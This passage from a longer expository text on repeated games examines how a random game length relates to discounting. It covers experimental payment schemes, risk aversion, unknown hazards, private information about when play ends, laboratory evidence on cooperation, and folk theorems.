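If players receive only the payoff of the last round, N, then a player's expected payoff is Σ P(N = t) x_t, where x_t is his payoff in round t. The discount weight on round t is therefore exactly the probability that the game stops at that round. Shaiderman mentions this as a known interpretation of discounting, and it is correct for the geometric case he studies.

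Experimenters can't run an endless game, so they usually end it at random and tell subjects the probability of another round. The experimenters must also decide which rounds to pay for. *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo, 2012) compares paying for every round, for the last round only, and for one round picked at random.

The three schemes weight the rounds differently. If the experimenter picks one round at random from a game of n rounds, each round has a 1/n chance of being picked, so round t gets the weight P(N = t)/t + P(N = t+1)/(t+1) + .... The table shows the weights under each scheme for the four-round example and for a game with a constant hazard of 0.25, scaled so that the first weight is 1.

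| Rounds that earn money | Lengths 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | Hazard of 0.25 after every round |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, ... |
| Last round only | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, ... |
| One round at random | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.46, 0.26, 0.15, ... |

Under a constant hazard, paying for every round and paying for the last one give the same weights. Paying for a random round puts too much weight on the start, because the first round can always be drawn and is more likely to be drawn when the game is short. Sherstyuk and colleagues call this a present-period bias. They report that experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma supported these predictions. In that game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

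Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, prove that paying for only the last round is the one scheme that always preserves players' preferences, whatever their attitude to risk. Their result covers games with geometric discounting in which players add up the utilities of separate rounds. Because a subject is paid for only one round, he never adds winnings from different rounds. If money has diminishing value to him, the utility u(x_t) replaces x_t in the formula. They cite a survey of experiments in leading journals, in which 56% paid for all rounds and 37.5% paid for one or more random rounds.

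Last-round payment works this way only if the hazard is constant. In a game with five certain rounds, like the race experiment, paying only for the last round would give the first four no weight.

### What the identity assumes

The derivation treated the length of the game as independent of play. In general, the expected payoff from round t is E[1{N ≥ t} x_t], and splitting this into P(N ≥ t) × E[x_t] requires independence. For the seller, N must also be independent of the buyer's value, because his revenue depends on that value. If buyers with high values tended to move away sooner, the seller would earn less from late rounds than P(N ≥ t) × E[x_t].

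Kangas studies games in which either player can leave after seeing what happened in the round. The split then generally fails, because whether the game continues depends on what the players have done. No single list of survival probabilities can represent every way a player might decide to leave.

Random endings have been part of game theory at least since Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which introduced games where the players' moves affect which situation they face next. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, every step of Shapley's games has a non-zero chance of ending play, so the game ends with probability 1 and expected payoffs are finite. If that chance is always at least ε, the probability of reaching round t is at most (1 − ε)^(t−1), and the expected length is at most 1/ε. Kangas proves the same bound for a game in which one player always leaves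 with probability at least ε. Shapley let the chance of ending depend on the situation and the moves, so a single discount sequence covers only games where it depends on neither. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later removed the chance of ending.

The derivation also added up the payoffs of separate rounds. This makes sense if the buyer eats the fish the same day and yesterday's meal doesn't change what today's is worth to him. It would not suit a novel sold in instalments, because the early chapters may be worth little to a reader who never gets the last one.

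Another assumption is risk neutrality, which Vanunts and Drutsa state explicitly in their 2019 paper. A risk-neutral player cares only about the expected total, not how much it may vary. In the four-day game, both of the buyer's plans are worth 0.75 on average, but the total ranges from 0 to 1.5 if the buyer refuses and from 0.3 to 1.2 if the buyer accepts. A buyer who dislikes risk would therefore accept.

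The assumption applies to the total, so a single round's payoff can still be a curved function of money. Economists who study saving use such functions. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, for example, each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before, but lifetime utility is still a sum weighted by survival probabilities.

The players must also receive no news about when the game will end, except that it has not ended yet. If the buyer found out on day one whether the fishmonger would stay for more than two days, he could raise his average surplus from 0.75 to 0.84 by accepting in the short games and refusing in the long ones. The identity would still hold for any fixed plan, but the buyer could choose a plan that depends on the news.

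Kim and Perchet make a related point about the "prophet", an imaginary player who sees all the rewards in advance. Survival probabilities act as discount weights for a gambler who decides as he goes, provided the game's length is independent of the rewards, but the prophet's result generally differs between a game of random length and a discounted one. Suppose the first day offers a reward of 1, the second offers 2, and there is an even chance of a second day. A prophet who also foresees the length takes 2 if there is a second day and 1 otherwise, so he averages 1.5. If both rewards are instead certain but the second has a discount weight of 0.5, each is worth 1, and the prophet can get no more than 1.

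Finally, the players get nothing when the game ends. Kangas makes this assumption and warns that a final reward would change the comparison between stopping and continuing. When the game's length is independent of play, a fixed final payment doesn't affect the buyer's choices, since he gets it whatever he does, but a refund on everything he has bought would affect them.

### Weights that rise

When every round counts equally, no distribution of game lengths can produce rising weights. Every game that lasts at least three rounds also lasts at least two, so reaching round 3 can't be more likely than reaching round 2. The irregular sequence 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 rises from round 2 to round 3, so it can't be a blend of fixed horizons.

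Weights that rise from one round to the next can still reflect a risk that the game ends, if the rounds differ in size. Suppose the fishmonger sells one fish on most days but two on day three, and the survival probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying each day's number of fish by its survival probability gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Last-round payment can also produce rising weights, as the table of payment schemes shows, because a game may be more likely to end after round 2 than after round 1.

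A sequence that starts at 1 can be a list of survival probabilities exactly when it never rises and tends to zero. If its sum is also finite, so is the expected number of rounds. A player with such weights need not expect the game to end, because he may just prefer to receive his share sooner.

### Impatience mixed with the risk of ending

Both reasons for discounting can apply at once. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied a consumer who doesn't know how long he will live. Yaari multiplied the utility of consumption at each age by the probability of being alive then and by a discount for time preference, which would apply even if survival were certain. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses only the survival probabilities.

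In a repeated game, let β be the factor by which a player discounts each round of delay when the payoff is certain to arrive, with β at most 1. His weights are then

γ_t = β^(t−1) × P(N ≥ t).

Game theorists often give both time preference and uncertainty about future interaction as reasons for discounting, without separating them. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, mention both and then define their discount factor as the probability that the game continues. Vanunts and Drutsa describe an estimate of this probability as one standard interpretation of the discount factor and mention patience as an alternative.

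A player's choices within the game depend only on the product γ_t, so they can't reveal its two factors. The weights 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 are consistent with any of the following:

| Time preference β | Survival probabilities for rounds 1 to 4 | Expected length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.889, 0.617, 0.274 | 2.78 |
| 0.8 | 1, 1, 0.781, 0.391 | 3.17 |

Three buyers described by these rows would respond the same way to every pricing rule, although the third, unlike the first, is sure of a second day. When β is below 1, the total weight Γ is smaller than the expected length of the game, and 1 minus the discount ratio exceeds the probability that the game will end.

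The weights limit how impatient the buyer can be. With β = 0.7, the probability of reaching round 2 would have to be 0.8/0.7, which is more than 1. In general, β can't be lower than the largest discount ratio, because the survival probabilities would then have to rise somewhere. For the weights 1, 1, 1, 0 the largest ratio is 1, so β must be 1. Geometric weights with γ = 0.75 allow any β from 0.75 to 1. If β = 0.75, the buyer is impatient and the game never ends, while if β = 1, he is perfectly patient and expects four rounds.

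Separating the factors therefore requires evidence from outside the game. Records of how long similar games lasted could help to estimate the survival probabilities. Alternatively, someone could offer the buyer a payment that arrives on day three even if the fishmonger has left. The buyer would weight this payment by β² alone, so the amount he would accept today instead would reveal β.

Experimenters can set both factors by shrinking the payoffs from round to round and ending the game at random. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) did this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using different combinations with the same overall discount rate. Subjects defected more in versions they could expect to last longer, so their behaviour did not depend only on the product of the two factors.

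## When uncertain length and impatience are not the same

Suppose two fishmongers each sell to the same kind of buyer for up to four days. The first may leave town on any night, and the probabilities that he is still there on days one to four are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The second certainly stays all four days, but his fish shrink to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of their original size on days two, three and four, and their price falls in proportion. The buyer's weights are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in both cases, so a risk-neutral buyer follows the same plan with either seller. The plans may differ if the buyer dislikes risk, expects a parting gift or hears when the seller plans to leave.

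### Risk over the total

A buyer with a value of 0.8 faces a price of 0.5. The price stays at 0.5 as long as he accepts, but falls permanently to 0.25 if he refuses on day one. The discount weights sum to 2.5 over all days and to 1.5 after day one, so accepting every day is worth 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 to him, while refusing on day one and accepting afterwards is worth 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.825. If the discounting comes from impatience, both totals are certain, so he refuses to get the larger one, whatever his attitude to risk.

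When the seller may leave, the buyer's total surplus depends on how long the seller stays. Suppose the buyer's satisfaction is the square root of that total, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

| Length of the game | Probability | Satisfaction if he always accepts | Satisfaction if he refuses on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.548 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.775 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.949 | 1.049 |
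| 4 | 0.2 | 1.095 | 1.285 |
| Average | | 0.846 | 0.794 |

The risk-averse buyer now accepts. Refusing would bring him a lower price only from day two onwards, so it is a bet that the game will last, and he needs better odds to take that bet than a risk-neutral buyer would. A seller who wants honest answers is therefore better off with a risk-averse buyer who fears that the seller will leave than with an impatient buyer who has the same weights.

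It also matters what the square root applies to. If the buyer takes the square root of each day's surplus and then adds up the days, an uncertain ending still gives the weights 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The shrinking fish give the weights 1, 0.894, 0.707 and 0.447, because half the surplus, for example, gives 0.707 of the satisfaction. The buyer therefore acts more patiently when the fish shrink than when the seller may leave.

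The same problem arises in experiments that shrink the payoffs for a few rounds and then end the game at random. Fréchette and Yuksel note that risk aversion changes how high the discount factor must be for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but they expect the change to be negligible at the levels usually found in laboratories. They also report that Sherstyuk and colleagues saw no difference in behaviour between subjects paid for every round and subjects paid only for the last, although only the first group faced risk over a running total.

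### Payments when the game ends

If a player receives b_t when the game stops after round t, his expected total is

Σ P(N ≥ t) x_t + Σ P(N = t) b_t.

With γ_t = P(N ≥ t) and h_t for the ending hazard, this equals

Σ γ_t (x_t + h_t b_t).

For example, if the buyer doesn't mind waiting, a refund of a tenth of everything he has spent works like a 10% price cut in every round, because he gets a tenth of each payment back.

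Other final payments can make buyers behave differently even if they would behave the same under any pricing rule. Suppose the price is always 0.5, and the fishmonger leaves a gift worth 0.2 for a buyer who bought on what turns out to be the last day. Buying on day t is then worth v − 0.5 + 0.2h_t, where h_t is the hazard on that day. With survival probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the hazards are 0.2, 0.375, 0.6 and 1, so the gift adds 0.04 on day one and more each day after. A perfectly patient buyer with a value of 0.47 therefore buys every day.

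An impatient buyer with the same value and weights has β = 0.8 and faces survival probabilities of 1, 1, 0.781 and 0.391. He is sure the fishmonger will still be there on day two, so the gift adds nothing on day one and he refuses.

### When nobody knows the hazard

So far the buyer has known the probability of each ending. Suppose instead that half of all fishmongers come back each morning with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.9, and that the buyer cannot tell which kind he has met. The chance that the game reaches round t is the average of the two cases:

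γ_t = (0.5^(t−1) + 0.9^(t−1))/2.

Each fishmonger has a constant hazard of not returning, but the discount ratio rises over time because a fishmonger who keeps coming back is probably one of the reliable ones.

| Round | Weight | Discount ratio | Probability that he is reliable | Expected rounds left, counting this one | Lowest value that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
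| 2 | 0.7 | 0.757 | 0.643 | 7.14 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.806 | 0.764 | 8.11 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.842 | 0.854 | 8.83 | 0.891 |

The last column assumes that the fishmonger tests the buyer in that round with a price of 0.5, and cuts it permanently to 0.45 if the buyer refuses. Under a fixed horizon, the buyer is more willing to accept 0.5 in later rounds, because fewer rounds remain in which he could benefit from the lower price. Here he expects more remaining rounds as time goes on, so he becomes less willing to accept. The ratio approaches 0.9, so he discounts the distant future almost as if he knew the fishmonger was reliable.

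Peter Sozou made this argument about hazards in continuous time in 1998. If the hazard is constant but unknown, and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). This is a hyperbolic discount function, which falls steeply at first and slowly later.

Two sequences from earlier sections arise in the same way. If every continuation probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The expected length is infinite, because the few fishmongers with continuation probabilities close to 1 raise the average without limit. If low continuation probabilities are more likely than high ones, with density 2(1 − γ), the weights are 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, the sequence Hutter found appealing.

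An unknown hazard also explains part of the earlier finding that some people would wait a day for an extra $10 next month but not today. A buyer with the weights in the table prefers 1 now to 1.3 next round, because 0.7 × 1.3 is only 0.91. He also prefers 1.3 in round 5 to 1 in round 4, and he still does when round 4 comes, because his discount ratio is then 0.84 and 0.84 × 1.3 is more than 1. An unknown hazard therefore doesn't explain why some people change their minds when the day arrives, unless each offer comes from a new fishmonger about whom they have learned nothing.

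### News about the ending

Until now the buyer has learned about the ending only by seeing that the game goes on, but a fishmonger may also tell him something about it. The survival probabilities are again 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the buyer is again risk-neutral with a value of 0.8. This time the price is 0.5 until he first refuses and 0.3 from then on.

| When he learns how long the fishmonger will stay | Expected surplus from his best plan |
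|---|---|
| Never, except by seeing him return | 0.75 |
| On the evening of day one | 0.77 |
| Before day one | 0.84 |

The survival probabilities, as judged before play, are the same in every row, so the weights are too. An impatient buyer in a game of known length would have nothing to learn and get 0.75 throughout.

To find the middle figure, start with what the buyer can earn once he knows how many days are left. With one day left he accepts and gets 0.3, and with two he accepts twice and gets 0.6. With three left he refuses once and then buys twice at 0.3, for 1.0. If he accepts on day one, he therefore expects

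0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.77,

where the last three terms weight each outcome by the probability of one, two or three further days. Refusing on day one is still worth only 0.75.

The same calculation works in games between two players. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, study a game with a random number of rounds, N, and a public signal before the first round and after each round. The signals may reveal nothing about the length, narrow it down gradually or reveal it outright. Neyman and Sorin call this an uncertain duration process, and assume that neither the length nor the signals depend on the players' moves. If the players learn only whether the game has ended, the weight on round t is P(N ≥ t)/E(N), which is the probability that the game reaches round t, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

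For zero-sum games Neyman and Sorin prove a recursive formula. Let V(s_0, ..., s_r) be the value of the game that remains after those signals, meaning the expected total that one player can secure and the other can hold him to. Then, as long as the game continues,

V(s_0, ..., s_r) = Ψ(E[V(s_0, ..., s_r, s_{r+1})]).

The expectation is over the next signal, and the value is zero once the game has ended. The operator Ψ, which goes back to Shapley, adds the expected value of later rounds to the current round's payoff and returns the value of the resulting one-round game. In the buyer's problem, no opponent is left to move once the seller has committed, so Ψ returns the larger of the values of accepting and refusing.

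When players have private information about the situation, the value has to depend on their beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The formula still holds but becomes much harder to solve.

News about the game's length matters less in some long games. Neyman and Sorin study the value divided by the expected number of rounds as that number grows. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one player has a strategy that secures an average of almost w in every game of at least 100 rounds. If the game ends earlier, he may fall short of w per round, but by less than 100 in total. In a game with an expected length of 10,000 rounds, this shortfall is at most 0.01 per expected round. If the opponent has a strategy that holds him to about w in the same sense, the value per expected round must approach w, whatever signals the players receive about the length.

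Such strategies exist in finite stochastic games where both players see the situation and each other's moves. Neyman and Sorin also cover games in which each player has private information about a fixed situation. In those games, the value per expected round also approaches a limit, and differs from it by at most a constant divided by the square root of the expected length. The expected length therefore has to be a hundred times greater to cut the bound to a tenth.

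The fishmonger's problem is not zero-sum, so these limits do not determine its outcome, but part of the reasoning still applies. If, under some strategies, no player can gain more than a small amount per round by switching in any sufficiently long game of known length, then the possible gain is almost as small under any uncertain length with a large enough average. Neyman and Sorin do not show that every game has such strategies, though.

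### When the players know different things about the last round

The fishmonger presumably knows his travel plans better than his customers do. If he knows his last day and the buyer doesn't, the seller has a fixed horizon, while the buyer still weights each day by the probability that the game lasts until then. A seller who hasn't committed may also reveal his last day through his prices.

Differences in what the players know about the game's length can matter however long the game is. In an endless zero-sum game where both players have private information, the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee may be less than the lowest average to which the other can hold him. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, proves that any number between these two payoffs is the value of a long finite game in which the players have different information about its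 length. When the signals about length are public, the values of these games approach a single limit as the games get longer.

Private information about the length can also make cooperation possible. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction leads both players to defect from the start. This argument requires the length to be common knowledge, meaning both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

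A very small gap in that chain stops the argument. In *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known* (1999), Neyman studies players who always know the length T to within a fixed number of rounds. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and they also know that they know it through about εT layers of "you know that I know". Neyman shows that equilibria can still approximate any feasible outcome, including cooperation, that gives each player at least what he could secure alone. In *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (1997), Renault studies players who each know an upper limit on the length but think the other may overestimate it. If they discount little and enough rounds remain, they can sustain any outcome that both prefer to a one-round equilibrium.

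*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) makes the mechanism easier to see with a model in which two partners decide each period whether to work or shirk. Working lowers a partner's own payoff by, say, 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each partner privately knows the period in which she will leave, and the partnership ends when either leaves. The exit times are independent, and after each period each partner stays with probability δ. The partners have no other reason to discount future payoffs.

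Each partner shirks in her own last period. In the period before that, she knows at most one more period is left, but her partner probably doesn't. If she works now, her partner will work next period if he exits later than she does, which has probability δ². With δ = 0.9, she gives up 1 now for an expected return of 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so she works. In general, if a partner gives up P by working and gains R when the other works, they can both keep working until one of them reaches her last period whenever δ² ≥ P/R. The same condition applies if neither partner knows her own exit time. Publicly announcing both dates would make them shirk from the start.

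Salmi then lets the two exit times coincide with probability α and stay independent otherwise. With the numbers above, the simple strategy in which each partner works until someone shirks or their own last period arrives can be an equilibrium only if α is below 1/3. Above that, a partner near the end suspects that the other is too, and the backward induction argument applies again.

Even so, Salmi proves that for almost any α below 1 there is an equilibrium with payoffs close to those of full cooperation, if the partners expect to stay long enough. Each partner always works at first, then starts shirking at random as their own exit approaches. A partner who keeps working through this phase probably has a later exit, so each further period of work restores some of the confidence that cooperation needs. Salmi suspects that the result fails if the exit times become more and more closely matched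 over time, because random shirking would then have to begin too early.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), published in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, tests one version of this. One player receives a signal equal to the true number of rounds, and the other receives a signal that is five fewer. Both know that the game is finite and that the other knows it, but the last round is not common knowledge. Defecting throughout is an equilibrium outcome, and so is cooperating until the second-last round. Many subjects cooperated.

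### Random endings against fixed horizons

A fixed horizon of four rounds and a constant hazard of 0.25 give the same total weight, 4. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tests whether people treat them alike, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 390 students in Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the same as the expected lengths in the die-roll sessions. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game.

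The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each kind, when most of the learning happened.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, continuation probability 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Always four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random, continuation probability 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
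| Always two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |

In single-round games, subjects cooperated 9% and 10% of the time in the two kinds of session. Subjects who knew they were in the last of four rounds cooperated about as rarely. They also cooperated less in the first round than subjects whose games ended at random, although both groups expected four rounds at that point.

In a separate exercise run by Dal Bó, 93% of subjects guessed the correct expected length of a random game or less, which suggests that few overestimate how long such games will last. Cooperation also depended on the payoffs. With a continuation probability of 1/2, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds when the payoffs made this an equilibrium outcome, and in 3% when they did not.

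The results differ in the direction the theory predicts, but not by the predicted amount. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a game of exactly four rounds, yet a third of subjects started by cooperating. Because the experiment compares two different discount sequences, it shows that total weight alone doesn't determine how people play, but it cannot show whether the reason for discounting matters when all the weights are the same.

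### Four ways to produce the same weights

Fréchette and Yuksel studied that question in an experiment with 192 subjects, who all played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.75. The experimenters produced this discount factor in four different ways.

In the first version, which had a standard random ending, each round led to another with probability 0.75. In the second, subjects played four certain rounds in which payoffs shrank by a quarter each time, and then faced a random ending with no further shrinking. The third used the standard random ending, but subjects played in blocks of four rounds and learned only at the end of a block whether the game had already stopped. If it had, the rounds after that point didn't count. The last version had four rounds with shrinking payoffs, then a single choice between cooperative and uncooperative play. Each option's payoffs equaled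 what that kind of play would have earned over the rest of an endless game, so they were ending payoffs of the kind described above.

In the first twelve games, mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium outcome at this discount factor. The experimenters ruled this out in the last six by cutting the reward for mutual cooperation.

| Version | Subjects | Average rounds played | First-round cooperation, first twelve games | First-round cooperation, last six games |
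|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random ending | 50 | 4.5 | 75% | 20% |
| Shrinking, then random ending | 48 | 7.5 | 53% | 25% |
| Random ending revealed in blocks | 42 | 6.1 | 61% | 18% |
| Shrinking, then one final choice | 52 | 5 | 68% | 18% |

Subjects in every version responded to the change in payoffs, as the basic theory predicts. But first-round cooperation rates in the first twelve games range from 53% to 75% across versions, even though the weights are identical. Shrinking payoffs can't fully explain this difference, because payoffs didn't shrink in the version with hidden endings, and subjects still cooperated significantly less there than in the standard version. Subjects played the most rounds in the two versions with the least cooperation.

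These differences do not contradict the theory, which allows many equilibria in the first twelve games and does not predict which one players will choose. The evidence is also limited, with three sessions for each version.

The final choice was a poor substitute for future rounds. In theory, players should use it to reward earlier cooperation and punish defection. In the three versions with a random ending, experienced subjects were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round five if both players had cooperated in round one than if only their partner had defected in that round. In the version with the final choice, the difference was 3 points. Cooperation in that version fell over the first four rounds, as it does in a finite game, and then jumped in the fifth.

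Subjects also seem to have used past games to learn about the chance that a game would continue. They already knew that this chance was 0.75 after each round, so the length of one game didn't help predict the length of the next. Under the standard ending, subjects were more likely to open with cooperation after a longer game, although the evidence for this is weak. The effect was clearer in the version with four shrinking rounds.

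### Discounting in bargaining experiments

In bargaining, the reason for discounting seems to make less difference. Fréchette and Yuksel mention a 1992 alternating-offers experiment in which bargaining could break down at random after a rejected offer. Its results were quite similar to those of earlier experiments with a shrinking pie.

A more recent experiment compared three ways of penalizing delay in alternating-offers games of two or three rounds. For 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen, a refusal either shrank the pie or postponed payment by a week or a month. For another 100 subjects online, a refusal postponed the next round of bargaining by a week. None of these versions had a random ending.

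The predicted opening offer changes sharply with the number of rounds. In a two-round game, the responder makes the last offer and could claim the whole shrunken pie, so the first offer has to match what that pie is worth to her. In a three-round game, the first proposer also makes the last offer and can therefore offer much less at the start.

| Cost of a refusal | Predicted first offer, two rounds | Actual | Predicted first offer, three rounds | Actual |
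|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pie shrinks | 40% | 42.3% | 16% | 43.4% |
| Payment comes later | 83.6% | 46.4% | 10.9% | 44.5% |
| Bargaining resumes a week later | 89.3% | 45.6% | 9.5% | 44.4% |

The three procedures led to similar offers, but this is weak evidence that people see them as equivalent. Subjects offered a little less than half of the pie regardless of what the theory predicted, so any difference in how they discounted would barely have shown in the offers. Refusal rates did vary, with responders turning down 12% to 23% of first offers when the pie shrank and 28% to 36% when the payment came later, perhaps because they knew less about how patient the other side was. In the online games, about half of the subjects dropped out before the end, and a program answered in their place.

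## How the tail of a discount sequence decides which agreements hold

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets x, which is more than 2, and the cooperator loses 3. If they play only once, both defect, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

If the players know which round is last, backward induction extends this result to the whole game. Nobody cooperates in round T, so cooperating in round T − 1 earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, each player ends with nothing instead of 2,000.

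With geometric discounting there is no last round to start from. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for ever. The threat is credible because a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect too. Cooperating for ever is worth 2/(1 − γ), while a betrayal brings x now and nothing afterwards. The agreement therefore holds if

2/(1 − γ) ≥ x, that is, if γ ≥ 1 − 2/x.

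For x = 5, the players need a γ of at least 0.6.

Other discount sequences require the same comparison in every round. Let Γ_t be the total weight of round t and all later rounds, divided by the weight of round t. The agreement holds if 2Γ_t ≥ x for every t, so for x = 5, Γ_t must never fall below 2.5. With geometric weights and γ = 0.75, Γ_t is always 4. With a four-round horizon, it also starts at 4 but falls to 1 in the last round.

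One sharp drop in the discount sequence can prevent cooperation in every earlier round. Suppose x = 4 and every discount ratio is 0.75, except that round 4 counts for only a tenth of round 3. From round 4 on, cooperating for ever is worth 8, so the players cooperate. In round 3 it is worth only 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8, which is less than 4, so they defect. In round 2, cooperating would bring 2 immediately, nothing in round 3 and the equivalent of 0.6 from later rounds, and the total of 2.6 is also less than 4. Cooperation fails in round 1 for the same reason, so it can begin only in round 4.

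This argument depends on the players knowing when the bad round will come. In *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games*, Barlo and Ürgün (2011) study players who share a discount factor that varies randomly and can get arbitrarily close to zero. A thesis on this model, *Stochastic discounting in repeated games*, proves that patient players can still sustain a wide range of agreements, presumably because they rarely expect a collapse soon. But on every equilibrium path, long runs of one-shot equilibrium play almost certainly occur eventually.

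### What patient players can agree on

Permanent cooperation is only one of many possible agreements. Results that describe the full range are known as folk theorems, because game theorists knew the first of them before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove one for endless games between two players with the same discount factor. Take any average payoffs that the players could reach together and that give each more than he could secure alone. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces those averages. (The next section drops the assumption of a common factor.)

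With x = 5, for example, the players could cooperate in two of every three rounds and let the first player betray the second in the remaining one. The first player would average 3 and the second only 1/3, which is still more than the second would get under permanent defection. Always defecting is also an equilibrium. We can therefore use a folk theorem to find which agreements can hold, but not to predict which one the players will reach.

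An earlier theorem by James Friedman covers agreements that both players prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. It relies on the simple threat of returning to that equilibrium permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin's punishments can be harsher, but they last only a fixed number of rounds, and a player who fails to carry out a punishment is punished in turn.

The set of equilibrium outcomes can change abruptly with the discount factor. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome when the discount factor is below 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 there are many others, including permanent cooperation.

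### An endless game that unravels

All this might suggest that finite games unravel and endless ones support cooperation between patient players. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example that refutes the second half. In their endless game, the discount ratio between round t − 1 and round t is

δ_t = 1/2 + g^t/2,

where g is a fixed number between 0 and 1. (They write γ for g.) The ratio falls towards 1/2 as the game goes on. But if g is close to 1, it stays close to 1 for a long time, so the players can be as patient as we like in any given round.

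With g = 0.99, they count round 2 at 99% of round 1, and the total weight is about 17. At the start, cooperating for ever is worth about 34, far more than the 5 from a betrayal when x = 5. Late in the game, though, the discount ratio is close to 1/2, and cooperating for ever is worth only about

2/(1 − 1/2) = 4.

Betrayal is then the better choice. With g = 0.99, this first happens in round 158, and the players can foresee it in round 1.

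A cleverer agreement would not sustain cooperation either. At x = 5, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 whatever the other does and raises the other's by 5, so each act of cooperation adds 2 to their joint payoff. A player accepts this loss only if his future payoffs are worth at least 3 to him now. Let J be the highest joint total that any equilibrium could give from some late round onwards. With a discount ratio of about 1/2, the future is worth at most J/2 to the two players together, which is enough to reward at most J/6 acts of cooperation today. Those acts add at most J/3, so the joint total is at most J/3 + J/2 = 5J/6. A positive J would exceed this limit, so J must be zero.

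So nobody cooperates late in the game, and the players can reason backwards from there as they would from a known last round. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome for every g below 1. By contrast, geometric weights with γ = 0.6 support permanent cooperation, although they total only 2.5.

The weights alone do not determine whether a game with a sequence like this behaves like a finite or an infinite one. Benoît and Krishna show this by changing x to 4 and keeping the same weights. Every discount ratio is above 1/2, so the total weight of the remaining game is always above 2, and cooperating for ever is always worth more than 4. Permanent cooperation is now an equilibrium outcome for every g, and when g is close enough to 1, the players can sustain any outcome that a folk theorem would allow.

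### When the chance of another round falls to zero

Backward induction works even when the players don't know which round will be the last, as long as they share knowledge of an upper limit on the game's length. Gregory Kavka was apparently the first to observe this, in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with a shopkeeper who can't make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years. He and his customer can be sure that they will trade fewer than 10^12 times, so in theory they should cheat each other today.

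The philosophers Becker and Cudd pointed out that players can reason backwards even if there is no upper limit on the number of rounds. If the probability of another round becomes small enough and stays small, they can work out a round after which defecting is always better, and start from there. The encyclopedia's objection is that each player would have to compute this round, expect the other to have computed it, and so on. Salmi and others showed that cooperation can survive when players have private information about when the game ends.

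Suppose, however, that the players know all the probabilities. In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) study games in which δ_t, now the probability of reaching round t after round t − 1, is always positive but falls to zero. If each player has finitely many actions and the one-round game has only one equilibrium, the players play that equilibrium in every round. Any other combination of actions gives someone at least a certain minimum gain from deviating, such as the 3 that a defector gains at x = 5, and eventually the future is worth too little to outweigh it. From that point on the players play the equilibrium, so they have no reason to play anything else in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

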